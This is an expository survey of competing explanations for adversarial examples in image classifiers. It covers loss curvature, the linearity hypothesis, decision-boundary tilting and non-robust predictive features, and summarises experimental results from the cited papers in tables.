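The middle term is the change in the loss that the gradient predicts when the input changes by r. The last term corrects for the curvature of the loss. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixel values, so for a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions.

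In a problem with two classes, the network changes its answer when the loss has risen by some amount c. Let g be the length of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. If the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest change that flips the label has an L2 norm of

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

Without curvature, this becomes c/g. The table gives some invented cases with c = 1.

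| Slope g | Curvature ν | Distance to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.22 |

Curvature brings the wrong label closer, but a steeper slope does too, even without curvature. In the last case, where the gradient is small and the curvature is high, the distance estimated from the gradient alone is 10, while the real distance is 0.22. This combination can therefore produce gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to an attacker although the adversarial examples remain.

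If the gradient points elsewhere, the formula gives only a lower limit on the distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group found that the two directions were fairly well aligned on CIFAR-10. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after some adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

The group trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, normally and then for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss near test images. It also narrowed the gap between weak and strong attacks, because one step in the direction of the gradient does almost as well as 20 when the loss is nearly linear. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, the ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and 0.2% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent.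 After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

### Penalising curvature

Lower curvature might have been a side effect of adversarial training and not the source of the robustness. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced curvature without training on the loss at adversarial examples. Their penalty was

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z is a vector of length 1 in the direction of a fast gradient sign step and h is a short distance. The penalty is zero if the gradient does not change along that step. The group chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most near it. They added the penalty to the ordinary loss and trained already finished networks for 20 more epochs. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, with attacks of 20 steps at an L∞ budget of 8/255. WideResNet is a larger network of a similar design.

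| Network | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet | Curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The best evidence that non-linearity near the data contributes to adversarial examples is that a penalty on changes in the gradient produced most of the robustness that adversarial training gives. This robustness held up in further tests, where the WideResNet kept 41.1% accuracy under a 100-step attack and 44.5% under an attack that does not use gradients.

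### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured non-linearity over the whole region that an attack may search. Their measure is

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where the maximum runs over all changes δ within the budget ε. It is the largest error that anyone could make by predicting the loss from its gradient at x. If the loss is 0.1 at an image, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.5, and the actual loss after the change is 2.1, the error is 1.5.

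The group trained CIFAR-10 networks against projected gradient descent with different numbers of steps, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and the networks had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy under attack was about 46%. Training against a weak attack had evidently made the loss so non-linear that the weak attack could not find the adversarial examples that remained within the budget.

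Qin's group then penalised γ directly, together with the size of the change in loss that the gradient predicts. The loss within the budget cannot rise by more than the sum of these two quantities. The group compared the method with its own implementations of adversarial training and the curvature penalty, but took the adversarially trained network at 16/255 from earlier work.

| Data and L∞ budget | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
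|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 85.3% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Curvature penalty | 84.5% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Local linearity penalty | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Local linearity penalty | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Local linearity penalty | 51.2% | 6.1% |

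On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, training with the penalty took two search steps per image and 7 hours in total, compared with 30 steps and 36 hours for adversarial training. Neither method worked at 16/255. The group suspected that this budget is too large for a fair test, since the attack could erase objects from a picture and add faint new ones.

Flattening can hide gradients, so other researchers needed to check these gains. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. The local linearity network kept 52.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the published figure. The two networks with the curvature penalty kept 38.5% and 33.7%, about three points less than their published figures. Eight of the other models lost more than 30 points. The much smaller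 drops for the flattened networks show that their robustness was mostly real.

Later methods use versions of the same penalty that need less computation. *SORA* (2026) describes one called ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. It picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value it would have if the loss changed linearly between the first two. This helps prevent a failure in which networks trained against one-step attacks abruptly lose their resistance to stronger attacks.

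### A straight loss and a steep network

These experiments made the loss more linear, but the hypothesis is about the function the network computes. The loss can curve even where that function is linear, because softmax and the logarithm add curvature. A two-class linear classifier with score s = w·x and loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ) is an example. At the decision boundary, the curvature of its loss in the direction of w is ‖w‖²/4. Doubling the weights quadruples this curvature, although the score is still linear and the boundary has not moved.

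Straightening the loss also limits its slope. The loss is never negative and is close to zero at a well-classified image, so if it were both straight and steep there, a small step downhill would make it negative. Qin and colleagues proved a bound of this kind, which explains why penalising γ alone was enough for 49.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.1% for the full method on the same network. The robustness might therefore come from a gentler slope as much as from less bending.

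Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, came closer to separating the effects of curvature and gradient size. They divided the curvature of the loss by the size of its gradient, so that multiplying the loss by a constant has almost no effect on the result. One penalty lowered this normalised curvature by using smoother activation functions and limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. Another applied only to the size of the gradient. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and attacked it with projected gradient descent.

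| Training | Average slope | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.1 | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Curvature penalty | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The curvature penalty cut the curvature to about a quarter but left the slope slightly steeper, and it gained only two points at either budget. The gradient penalty gained more than 20 points, even though it left the network more curved. It also lowered the curvature, so its effect is not due to slope alone, but evidently a nearly linear function can still be steep enough to fool. Once the slope was small, reducing the curvature as well gained another 2.3 points at the smaller budget and 4.6 at the larger. A bigger gain at the larger budget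 is expected, because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance.

Too little non-linearity can also reduce robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends in adversarially trained networks. One of their functions is x/(1 + e^(−αx)), whose second derivative peaks at α/2. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was highest when this peak was between 4 and 10, and lower on either side. They attribute the decline below 4 to networks being unable to represent complex enough functions. They explain the decline above 10 by how the loss curves as the weights change, not as the image changes, so it does not directly support the pocket picture. They also trained only one network per setting.

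### The shape of the decision boundary

The boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their logits are equal. Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes a network ten times as steep but leaves this boundary where it was, so the boundary's own curvature measures bending without mixing in slope. Let F be the correct logit minus the rival one. Along a unit vector v that lies in the boundary, the curvature is

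−vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖,

where H now contains the second derivatives of F. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that published formulas for this quantity disagreed. One left out the division by ‖∇F‖, which would make steeper networks appear more curved.

One study measured the curvature of decision boundaries near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, using a smooth activation function so that second derivatives exist. For each image, it searched for the nearest boundary point and then for the nearest ones in directions at right angles to those already found. Here, negative curvature means that the wrong class bulges towards the image, and positive curvature means that the boundary curls around the image. A small round pocket of the wrong class would have strong negative curvature in every direction.

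The boundaries of ordinary networks tended to have negative curvature on average, but every boundary point curved positively in some directions and negatively in others, which does not fit a round pocket. Paiton's group also found that the boundary stays close to an image across many perpendicular directions, which is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets of any shape.

In these measurements, non-linearity and vulnerability went together. The decision boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and adversarial training flattened it in both places. It was also more curved in the directions that the attack found than in random ones. The boundary's curvature and distance depended much more on the type of training than on the network's design or its accuracy on ordinary images.

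Many pockets would also increase the boundary's total area, since each has its own surface. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, estimated this area from the share of sampled points close to the boundary. Among convolutional networks trained on three image collections, those with a smaller boundary area were more accurate. The relation was less stable for fully connected networks. Because the comparison concerns accuracy on ordinary images, it only indirectly supports the idea that a simpler boundary makes a network harder to fool.

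Szegedy's group fooled linear classifiers on MNIST with adversarial examples. These classifiers have flat boundaries between classes, so curvature cannot explain their adversarial examples. An adversarial example requires only that the boundary be close to the image, and a flat boundary can be as close as a curved one.

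## Linearity and tilted boundaries as the cause

Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed a rival explanation, that linearity causes adversarial examples. When a linear function has thousands of inputs, a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in its output.

### The dot-product argument

Take a single unit that computes a weighted sum w·x of n pixel values. If an attacker adds η to the image, the sum changes by w·η. An L∞ budget of ε limits each entry of η to between −ε and ε, so the largest increase comes from raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w). If m is the average absolute value of the weights, then

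w·η = ε·Σ|wᵢ| = εmn.

An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel contributes about 0.01, but the sum rises by 7.84. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the sum then typically moves by εm√n, which is 0.28, or 28 times less. This would explain why random noise does little harm.

The effect grows with the number of pixels. For a colour image with 150,528 values, and again with m = 0.1, an ε of 1/255 can shift the sum by 59. Since 1/255 of the full range is the smallest difference that digital images usually store, Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when the image contains much stronger signals.

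A neural network is not linear as a whole, but its designers choose parts that are nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. ReLU units are straight on either side of zero. Maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, are also made of straight pieces. If the loss is roughly linear within the budget, then

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·∇ₓL,

and the gradient takes the place of w. The most damaging change is therefore ε·sign(∇ₓL), which is the fast gradient sign method. For a linear classifier with two classes, no attack with the same L∞ budget can do better. For a network, the method works only as well as the linear approximation, so its success rate is a test of the hypothesis.

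### The evidence of 2014

Goodfellow's group ran the attack on several models. The last column gives the average confidence of the wrong answers.

| Model | Data and ε | Error under attack | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
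| Radial basis function network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A single step along a straight line fooled the deep networks almost as often as the linear model. The radial basis function network provided a contrast because it does not behave like a linear function. Its confidence in a class is high only close to a learned centre and falls rapidly with distance. It still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but its confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits.

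The models also differed on pure noise. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so a linear model should be confident about images that show nothing. Given random noise, the maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit 98.35% of the time. Softmax regression did so 59.8% of the time, and the radial basis function network never did. Goodfellow and colleagues then tried to build deeper networks with units similar to radial basis functions, but every version that curved enough to resist attack fitted its training data badly. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

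"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" traced the logits of a maxout network on one image of a 4 as ε, the size of the perturbation, varied. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the network gave wrong answers over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the network would have been wrong only over short ranges of ε before returning to the right answer. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact endpoint, the same perturbation should work on many images, and on other models with similar weights.

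Different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Under the linear hypothesis, this might happen because deep networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. To test this, Goodfellow's group made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, softmax regression and a radial basis function network. When softmax regression and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The radial basis function network and the maxout network did so 54.3% of the time. These results fit the hypothesis, but two models could also agree because they rely on the same patterns in the data, linear or not. The group accepted that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

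### The path to an adversarial example

A single image of a 4 is weak evidence about the shape of the logits, but Carlini and Wagner repeated the check on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, using their own stronger attack. As they moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial example, the logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

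Softmax makes this regularity hard to see in the output probabilities. When a logit rises steadily, the probability of its class follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for much of the path and then climbing quickly. A network's prediction can therefore appear to change suddenly even though its logits change almost linearly.

A correlation above 0.9 still allows some bending. For example, the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, although its slope rises from zero to twice its average. The result rules out large swings on the way to an adversarial example, but does not show that the gradient at the original image predicts the whole path.

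Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured linearity exactly. Along a straight line through the input space, a ReLU network changes slope only where one of its units switches on or off. Their algorithm finds every such point, dividing the line into pieces on which the network is perfectly linear. They used it to examine the regions around test images and rejected the core assumption of the linear explanation on several networks. This need not conflict with the high correlations, because a line can have many pieces with nearly equal slopes, and a correlation is more sensitive to how much the slope changes than to how often.

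### Does a larger image make a network easier to fool?

The quantity εmn grows with n, so the argument seems to imply that larger images are easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the activation w·x also grows with n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. A shift of 7.84 flips the answer if the score was 2 but not if it was 50, so only the ratio of the shift to the activation matters, and that ratio stays constant as n grows.

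They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels, n, by 51. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine, which tries to leave a wide margin between the classes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To misclassify 99% of the test digits, the attack needed an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing by √n gives about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

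Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, reached a different answer for neural networks. They pointed out that m does not stay fixed as n grows. Before training, the usual practice is to give a unit with d inputs random weights whose variance is proportional to 1/d, so that signals neither explode nor vanish from layer to layer. The typical weight is then proportional to 1/√d, and an L∞ attack shifts the unit's output in proportion to

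ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

For the 784-pixel example, weights with variance 1/784 have an average absolute value of about 0.028, which reduces the shift from 7.84 to 2.2. With weights scaled this way, the shift grows more slowly with image size than the εmn formula suggests for constant m. But the unit's ordinary output does not grow at all, because the random weights have no relation to the image, so the shift increases relative to that output as images get larger.

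Simon-Gabriel's group proved that the same √d growth holds for untrained deep ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Smaller starting weights would reduce the gradients, but in a deep network they would also weaken the signal so much that training became impossible.

Because training changes the weights, the group also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on ordinary images was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, which predicts the damage from a small L∞ attack, still grew in proportion to √d. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64, so it should multiply that sum by 8. Adversarial training weakened the dependence and, when strong enough,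 removed it, but by then accuracy on ordinary images had started to fall.

Both groups enlarged images without adding useful information, but only the networks became more vulnerable, probably because their weights differed from those of Tanay and Griffin's classifier. That classifier was strongly regularised, and its weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, so they lined up with the digits at either size. The networks' weights seem to have kept some of their initial randomness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the difference grew with √d. This suggests that away from the training data, a network partly keeps the gradients it had before training. If so, higher dimension increases vulnerability only when the weights are poorly aligned with the images.

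### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Linear behaviour is not sufficient to cause adversarial examples, even in a classifier with many inputs. Tanay and Griffin built a counterexample using images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel on the right about the same weight.

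The dot-product argument applies to this classifier, since an attack can change thousands of pixels at once. But the difference between the classes also adds up over those pixels. An attack has to turn the right half of the image grey to reach the boundary, and has to turn it from black to white to make the classifier as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one. A person would then change the label too, so the altered image is not an adversarial example.

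The MNIST evidence for linearity is also open to dispute. In the original experiments, a logistic regression classifier, which is linear, separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error but got 99% of perturbed images wrong at ε = 0.25. Tanay and Griffin noted that changes of this size are easy to see, and that their pattern resembles the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The changes that fool GoogLeNet are imperceptible and look like fine-grained noise, so the two cases may have different causes.

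Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, started the linear model's weights at the difference between the average digits and trained with L2 weight decay. The error under the same attack fell from 99% to 59%, while the error on ordinary digits rose to 4%. Some of the altered digits were ambiguous even to people. The new model was just as linear, so much of the original vulnerability evidently came from the particular weights that training had found.

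Galloway and colleagues also trained the linear model on adversarial examples. An L∞ attack can change the model's output by up to ε·Σ|wᵢ|, and this training reduced the sum by leaving most weights close to zero. The model was then right about 71% of the time at ε = 0.25. But setting a few well-chosen pixels to 1 could reduce its accuracy to chance, so a linear classifier can gain resistance in one norm by losing it in another.

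### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed an alternative to the linear explanation: adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data. Natural images fill only a small region of the space of possible images. The boundary must separate the classes within that region, but it also extends outside it, where the training data barely constrain its angle. It can therefore tilt until it is nearly parallel to that region and close to the images.

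Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose every image has two coordinates, a and b. In class I, a is −1, and in class J, a is +1. In both classes, b varies around 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Let the boundary pass through the origin, with its perpendicular at an angle θ to the a axis. The classifier's score is then

a·cos θ + b·sin θ,

and a positive score means class J. At θ = 0 the classifier uses only a, which is what separates the classes. As θ approaches 90°, it relies more and more on b, which carries no information about the class.

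| Tilt θ | Distance from class centre to boundary | Error on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0% |
| 85° | 0.087 | below 0.0001% |
| 88.3° | 0.030 | 0.1% |

Tilting the boundary by 85° has almost no effect on accuracy, but it brings the boundary more than ten times closer. The smallest change that crosses it is then 0.087, nearly all of it in b, so the coordinate that identifies the class hardly changes. The altered image has a value of b that ordinary images almost never have, so a test set would not include it.

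In general, if i and j are the average images of the two classes, the average distance to the boundary is

½ · ‖j − i‖ · cos θ.

θ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. Robustness is greatest at θ = 0, the angle of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. Tanay and Griffin also calculated that, for Gaussian data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of images.

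### What makes a boundary tilt

A boundary can tilt that far when it fits noise. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a training image at (−1, 0.03) is wrongly labelled J. A boundary through the origin can put this image on J's side only if it tilts more than 88.3° (tan θ > 1/0.03). Fitting this one wrong label therefore moves the boundary to within 0.03 of both class centres.

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explained how weight decay prevents this. A linear classifier's score is the distance from the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖, the length of its weight vector. Scaling the weights doesn't move the boundary, but it changes which images matter in training. The table shows the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), for an image at a distance of 1 from the boundary, where s is the score in favour of the training label.

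| ‖w‖ | Loss if on the correct side | Loss if on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.744 |

With large weights, only the images on the wrong side of the boundary contribute to the loss, so training tilts the boundary to accommodate them. With small weights, the loss is nearly a straight line, so moving any image further onto its correct side lowers the loss by about the same amount. One mislabelled image then has little effect among thousands of ordinary ones, and training increases the images' average distance from the boundary. L2 regularisation limits the tilt by keeping the weights small. If the regularisation is too strong, the classifier ignores useful detail and makes more mistakes.

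In an earlier paper, Tanay and Griffin tested the idea on the half-black, half-white images after replacing 5% of them with pure noise. With regularisation, the boundary tilted by 3° and the classifier had no strong adversarial examples. Without it, the classifier fitted all the noise, the boundary tilted by 87°, and faint, meaningless-looking changes could flip the answer. These changes resembled the ones that fool GoogLeNet, although the classifier was linear. On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4° to 83°, and test error was lowest between those two extremes.

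Regularisation helps only if the size of the weights corresponds to distances between images. Tanay and Griffin showed this by whitening the MNIST images, a standard step that rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, which greatly magnifies directions in which the original images barely vary. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels could change its classification. That figure is so small mainly because whitening magnified rounding errors, but the result still shows that high test accuracy does little to constrain where the boundary lies.

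Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of tilting, which would bring back over-fitting as a cause in a narrower form. Their evidence for networks is limited. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with two levels of weight decay. The stronger setting cut test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the changes needed to fool the network became larger and easier for people to interpret. But they compared adversarial examples for only ten digits, and they reported that weight decay helped less as networks became deeper.

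However much a single flat boundary tilts, it is close to an image only in directions near the boundary's perpendicular. Paiton's group found that the boundaries of real networks are close in many mutually perpendicular directions. Tilting could still be part of the explanation, but a network would need many tilted boundaries, or a curved one, to match that finding.

### A controlled comparison of causes

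In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues tried to compare several proposed causes by varying one at a time and applying the fast gradient sign method.

They tested linearity by training MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay. The accuracy curves under attack crossed repeatedly, so no setting was consistently more robust. The confidence curves separated clearly, so the group linked linearity more to networks' confidence in their mistakes than to the mistakes themselves. This is a weak test of linearity because weight decay makes a network's weights smaller but does not necessarily make the network less linear.

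Li and colleagues then examined softmax's requirement that class probabilities add up to 1, which means that lowering the probability of the right class raises that of some other class. They replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, which reduced confidence under attack. Accuracy was higher than with softmax when ε was below 0.1 and lower when it was above. When they also replaced the final layer's weighted sums with a measure of distance from learned patterns, accuracy under attack improved substantially.

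Their other experiments varied the data:

- Networks became easier to fool as the number of MNIST classes rose from two to ten, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000.
- On CIFAR-10, removing the training images that ten shallow classifiers all got wrong made a deeper network more robust, with a slight loss of ordinary accuracy.
- Robustness followed the spacing of the classes in three artificial tasks, each with 11 classes and the same number of images.

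In the spacing experiment, bands of pixel brightness were the easiest classes to defend. These bands are far apart compared with the variation inside each one. ImageNet categories came second. The most vulnerable task was identifying the editing style applied to a photograph, where two photographs in the same style can differ far more than two differently styled versions of one photograph. Making the brightness bands overlap also reduced robustness.

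Li and colleagues concluded that geometric factors, such as the spacing of the classes, tend to cause adversarial examples more directly, while statistical factors make the problem worse, especially by increasing the model's confidence in wrong answers. The spacing result supports the emphasis on distance to the boundary. It also makes adversarial examples harder to define, because a small change can turn one editing style into another, and a person might then agree with the new label.

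The choice of attack limits the comparison. The group deliberately used a weak one-step method because a strong one might have reduced every model to similar accuracy. But the higher accuracy of the distance-based final layers could be partly due to gradient masking, since their outputs flatten far from the learned patterns.

### Steep lines and flat ones

Robust networks are more linear near their inputs than ordinary networks, the opposite of what we would expect if linearity caused adversarial examples. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared ImageNet models on 10,000 images and found that the departure from linearity was about 100 times smaller in robust models than in an ordinarily trained one. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise found much less non-linearity in networks trained with DiffAI, which trains for provable robustness. Qin and colleagues had earlier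 made networks robust by penalising departures from linearity.

The conflict disappears once slope and straightness are kept apart. Near an image, let the correct logit lead a rival by m, and let G be the sum of the absolute values of the gradient of that lead. If the lead is linear, an L∞ attack reduces it by εG, so it changes the label when

ε = m/G.

Here are two invented networks that are both perfectly linear around an image.

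| Network | Lead m | Slope G | Smallest ε that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Nearly flat | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

The second network is less confident but five times harder to fool. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) tested this kind of ratio on CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that it predicted their robustness fairly accurately. Adversarial training reduced both the lead and the slope, but it improved robustness because the slope fell by proportionally more.

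Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of gradient penalty and with adversarial training, and similarly found that vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average size of the gradient, whichever method had produced it. However, their attack changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of the full range, and curvature matters more when larger changes are allowed.

A linear classifier cannot get the same benefit by shrinking its weights, because m and G then fall together. A function that is nearly flat around every image but still gives different classes different answers has to change more steeply somewhere in between, so it must be nonlinear. Goodfellow's group defended deep networks on the grounds that a network with a hidden layer can at least represent such a function, although ordinary training does not favour learning one.

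## Predictive features that small perturbations can flip

A network may respond strongly to tiny changes in an image because those changes carry information about the label. Some patterns are faint but still predict the label, and a network can use them only by responding to them strongly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that adversarial examples can arise directly from such patterns, which are real properties of the data even though people do not notice them. An attack on a photograph of a cat would then replace faint patterns typical of cats with faint patterns typical of dogs, without visibly changing the cat.

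### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas's group defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it averages 0 and has a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the usefulness of a feature is its correlation with the label:

E[y·f(x)],

where E is the average over the data. Its usefulness under attack is

E[min y·f(x + δ)],

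where the minimum runs over all changes δ within the perturbation budget. A robust feature has a positive value for both. A useful but non-robust feature has a clearly positive value for the first and a negative value for the second, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one robust feature and many weak ones. One coordinate of each input equals the label y, which is 1 or −1, with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is Gaussian, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak coordinate has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it almost always has the right sign. When y = 1, an L∞ attack with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can move the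 expected value of that average from 0.03 to −0.03.

| Feature | Accuracy | Usefulness | Accuracy under attack | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.84 |
| Average of the weak coordinates | 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.1% | −0.95 |

Training for accuracy alone favours the weak coordinates. The attack makes many small shifts that add up, as in the dot-product argument of Goodfellow's group, but here it exploits the same weights that make the classifier accurate.

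Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier for this data can be both very accurate and robust. After the attack, inputs of class +1 with a correct strong coordinate have the same distribution as unattacked inputs of class −1 with a wrong one. Inputs with a wrong strong coordinate make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It must therefore misclassify at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that resemble them, which limits its robust accuracy to 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. More training data cannot raise this limit, though it can fix the shortage of examples that Schmidt's group studied.

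Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, objected that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the table's example, the attack usually makes the wrong label the more likely one, so even an ideal classifier would change its answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also argued that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because the standard datasets have well-separated classes. The account of Ilyas's group does not depend on the trade-off. They gave another example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a non-robust one.

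They also worked out how adversarial training changes the weight of each feature when both classes are Gaussian. The best ordinary classifier weights each independent coordinate by its class average divided by its variance. Suppose coordinate a averages ±1 with a variance of 1, and coordinate b averages ±0.1 with a variance of 0.0025. Their weights are 1 and 40, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. A typical input has a score of 5, but moving b by 0.2 lowers the score to −3. Training against L2 attacks keeps the averages and replaces each variance s with

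s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.25, the weights become 0.69 and 0.36. No L2 change of 0.2 can now flip the typical input, but accuracy falls to about 85%. Adversarial training thus acts like extra noise, which mostly reduces the influence of narrow, easily flipped features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) similarly finds that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features, which also makes the remaining features overlap less inside the network.

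### Keeping only what a robust network uses

If non-robust features cause the weakness, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas's group used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, they recorded g(x), the activations of the network's last hidden layer.
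3. They picked another training image at random, ignoring its label, and altered it by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to bring its activations close to g(x). The altered image received the label of x.
4. They trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way.

The starting image is random, so it has no relation to the new label. Any feature that the robust network does not measure stays roughly as it was in that image, so only the features in g should predict the label. As a control, the group repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with L2 attacks.

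| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

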